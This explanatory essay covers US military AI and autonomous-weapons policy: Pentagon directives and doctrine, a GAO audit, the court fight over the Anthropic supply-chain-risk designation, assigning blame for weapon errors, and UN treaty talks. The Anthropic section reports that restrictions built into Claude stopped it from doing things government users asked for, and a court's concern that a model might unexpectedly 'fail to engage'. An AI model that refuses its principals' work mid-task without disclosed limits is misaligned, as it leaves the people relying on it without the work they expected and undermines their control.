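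Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first, but he wanted Congress to write human judgement into law. His trust has some basis, because commanders don't want weapons that shoot down their own aircraft. Patriot shows the limits of that trust, because the Army believed the system was reliable and relied on it too much.

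A Senate committee has approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill leaves "appropriate levels" as vague as the directive does, but the reports would give Congress information to check.

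### Other changes at the Pentagon

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

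The chapter is about the future and does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, and the same revision gave more attention to reducing civilian harm. But the chapter conflicts with the Pentagon's public statements. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Another told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and Phalanx has been able to fire by itself for decades. The officials may have meant only newer AI software, or may have counted the decision to switch a weapon on as keeping a human in the loop.

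Hegseth has also tried to speed up approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises his 28 September order on counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the dangers of delay as well as those of using the weapon, and any refusal must come with a signed explanation. Some details may differ in the corrected copy that Hegseth issued in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

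There is a good argument for this, because a base without defences can lose people while its request awaits approval. The memo also leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged. But requiring a signature only for refusals makes approving a request easier than refusing one. A tester who has 300 clean trials and wants 3,000 now has to justify the delay in writing.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want it to have some of the powers of an armed service, including powers over buying equipment. One organisation might then develop a weapon, seek approval for it and supply it to the troops. Special Operations Command already combines similar roles. The arrangement could help designers and users,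 who at present may never meet, work more closely, but it makes an independent review more important.

### What the watchdog found

Approval is only as good as the work behind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 on how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including software to identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives their answers:

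| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The system's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage, when a team may not have decided how to monitor its system. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in themselves.

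For weapons, though, part of this is compulsory. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for carrying out the tenets. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April, and that the office responsible for the work had filled three of its 10 posts. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter defining its responsibilities. Officials approving a weapon could therefore have to certify it against unfinished guidance.

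### When the supplier sets limits

A company that supplies an AI model can also restrict how the armed forces use it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It accepted some military work, and NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. After negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

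On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The government argues that commanders have to know a system will work when they need it, and that an elected government decides how its forces fight. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. The judges thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on the model might "fail to engage".

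Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law to cover threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

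A supplier's restriction works much like a rule of engagement, though no competent authority issued it. How much it harms the chain of command depends on whether the commander knows about it. He can plan around a limit written into the contract, as he plans around a missile's range, or buy another model. An unexpected refusal in the middle of a battle is a fault, whatever the reason. The majority relied partly on the danger of such a refusal, since the two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed a particular operation overseas. The company's argument is strongest for limits written into the contract, because a manufacturer that doubts its product can do a job has good reason to say so and not to sell it for that purpose.

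NSPM-11 favors the government. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The order is less clear on whether a company may build in a limit that it discloses before delivery. If the government has such limits removed, it loses a check, and its own officials must decide whether the model is reliable enough.

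### Errors that nobody foresaw

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for an AI tool's lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That principle is easy to apply when an operator sends a drone to a place he knows to be full of civilians. It is harder to apply to the loitering weapon in the previous section, which destroyed a bus because an enemy had made it emit a copy of a radar's signal. Several kinds of responsibility might apply in that case.

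| Kind of responsibility | Who would answer | What somebody would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal, for one's own act | The commander or operator | Intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness |
| Criminal, for subordinates | The commander | That people under him committed crimes, and that he knew or should have known and failed to act |
| Disciplinary | Anyone in the chain of command | Disobedience or a lack of proper care |
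| International | The government | That its forces broke international law |
| Civil | The manufacturer | Usually a defect in the weapon |

The commander is unlikely to be guilty of a crime if he had no reason to expect the trick. The law that makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes would not apply, because a machine cannot commit a crime. He might still be liable for his own decision to activate the weapon. If intelligence officers had warned him about false radar signals and he launched anyway, he may have been reckless, even though he did not foresee that particular bus. The same could apply if he used the weapon in untested conditions, or left it searching long after his information was out of date.

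The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a death. The designers may have warned that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes, and they cannot control what it does in the field. The commander did not choose the bus. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

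The usual reply, made by Schmitt among others, is that whoever activates the weapon answers for it. A soldier who fires artillery into a wood does not know whom the shells will hit, but he still answers for the decision to fire, judged on what he knew at the time. On this view, a commander who cannot predict a weapon's behavior well enough to accept responsibility for it should not activate it.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for using the weapon. It does not ensure that somebody is to blame for every death, but the law that applies to people doesn't ensure that either. Nobody was court-martialled for Flight 655, although people made every decision. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability, so a government can compensate people even when no individual is guilty.

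What an autonomous weapon changes is who could have seen the error coming. Suppose officials approve a weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and the force uses it 5,000 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

**1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%,**

and the expected number is five. The commander who activates the weapon once runs a risk of 0.1%, and can honestly say that he did not expect a mistake. The officials who approved it could be almost certain that mistakes would happen, though not where or to whom. A rule that puts all the responsibility on whoever activates the weapon therefore puts it on the person for whom the error was least predictable.

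Inquiries also tend to focus on the people closest to the launch, as they did with the Patriot officer in April 2003 and the captain of the Gettysburg. Both officers had made mistakes, but reprimanding an officer does not correct a target profile. An operator who expects to be blamed for the software's errors may also stop using it, even where it would save lives.

Manufacturers are often protected from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. This protection makes sense if the government chose the design, and it moves responsibility back to the officials who approved the design.

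It would be more accurate to divide responsibility by decision. The officials would answer for the failure rate they accepted and the conditions they approved, the commander for the place, time and targets, and the operator for the settings and for what he could see. Each would have to sign for his decisions beforehand, in terms an investigator could check. Directive 3000.09 already requires most of the approvals, but does not assign responsibility if the approved failure rate turns out to be wrong. Dividing responsibility also creates a risk that each person will assume somebody else has checked, as happened with the no-strike list at Kunduz.

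### The talks at the United Nations

A government that divides responsibility in this way binds only itself. States have discussed common rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle rules out blaming the software but does not specify which person should answer for an error.

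In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be a treaty. The experts produced a text in September 2026, after removing some provisions. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a sentence that all the others accept. In November the members decided to work on an instrument until 2028.

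Many governments want to move faster. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution that set up further consultations on these weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need consent from Russia or America, but neither country joined the mine treaty. A text that every member of the convention accepts would cover the countries that build the most capable weapons, but would probably impose weaker requirements on them.
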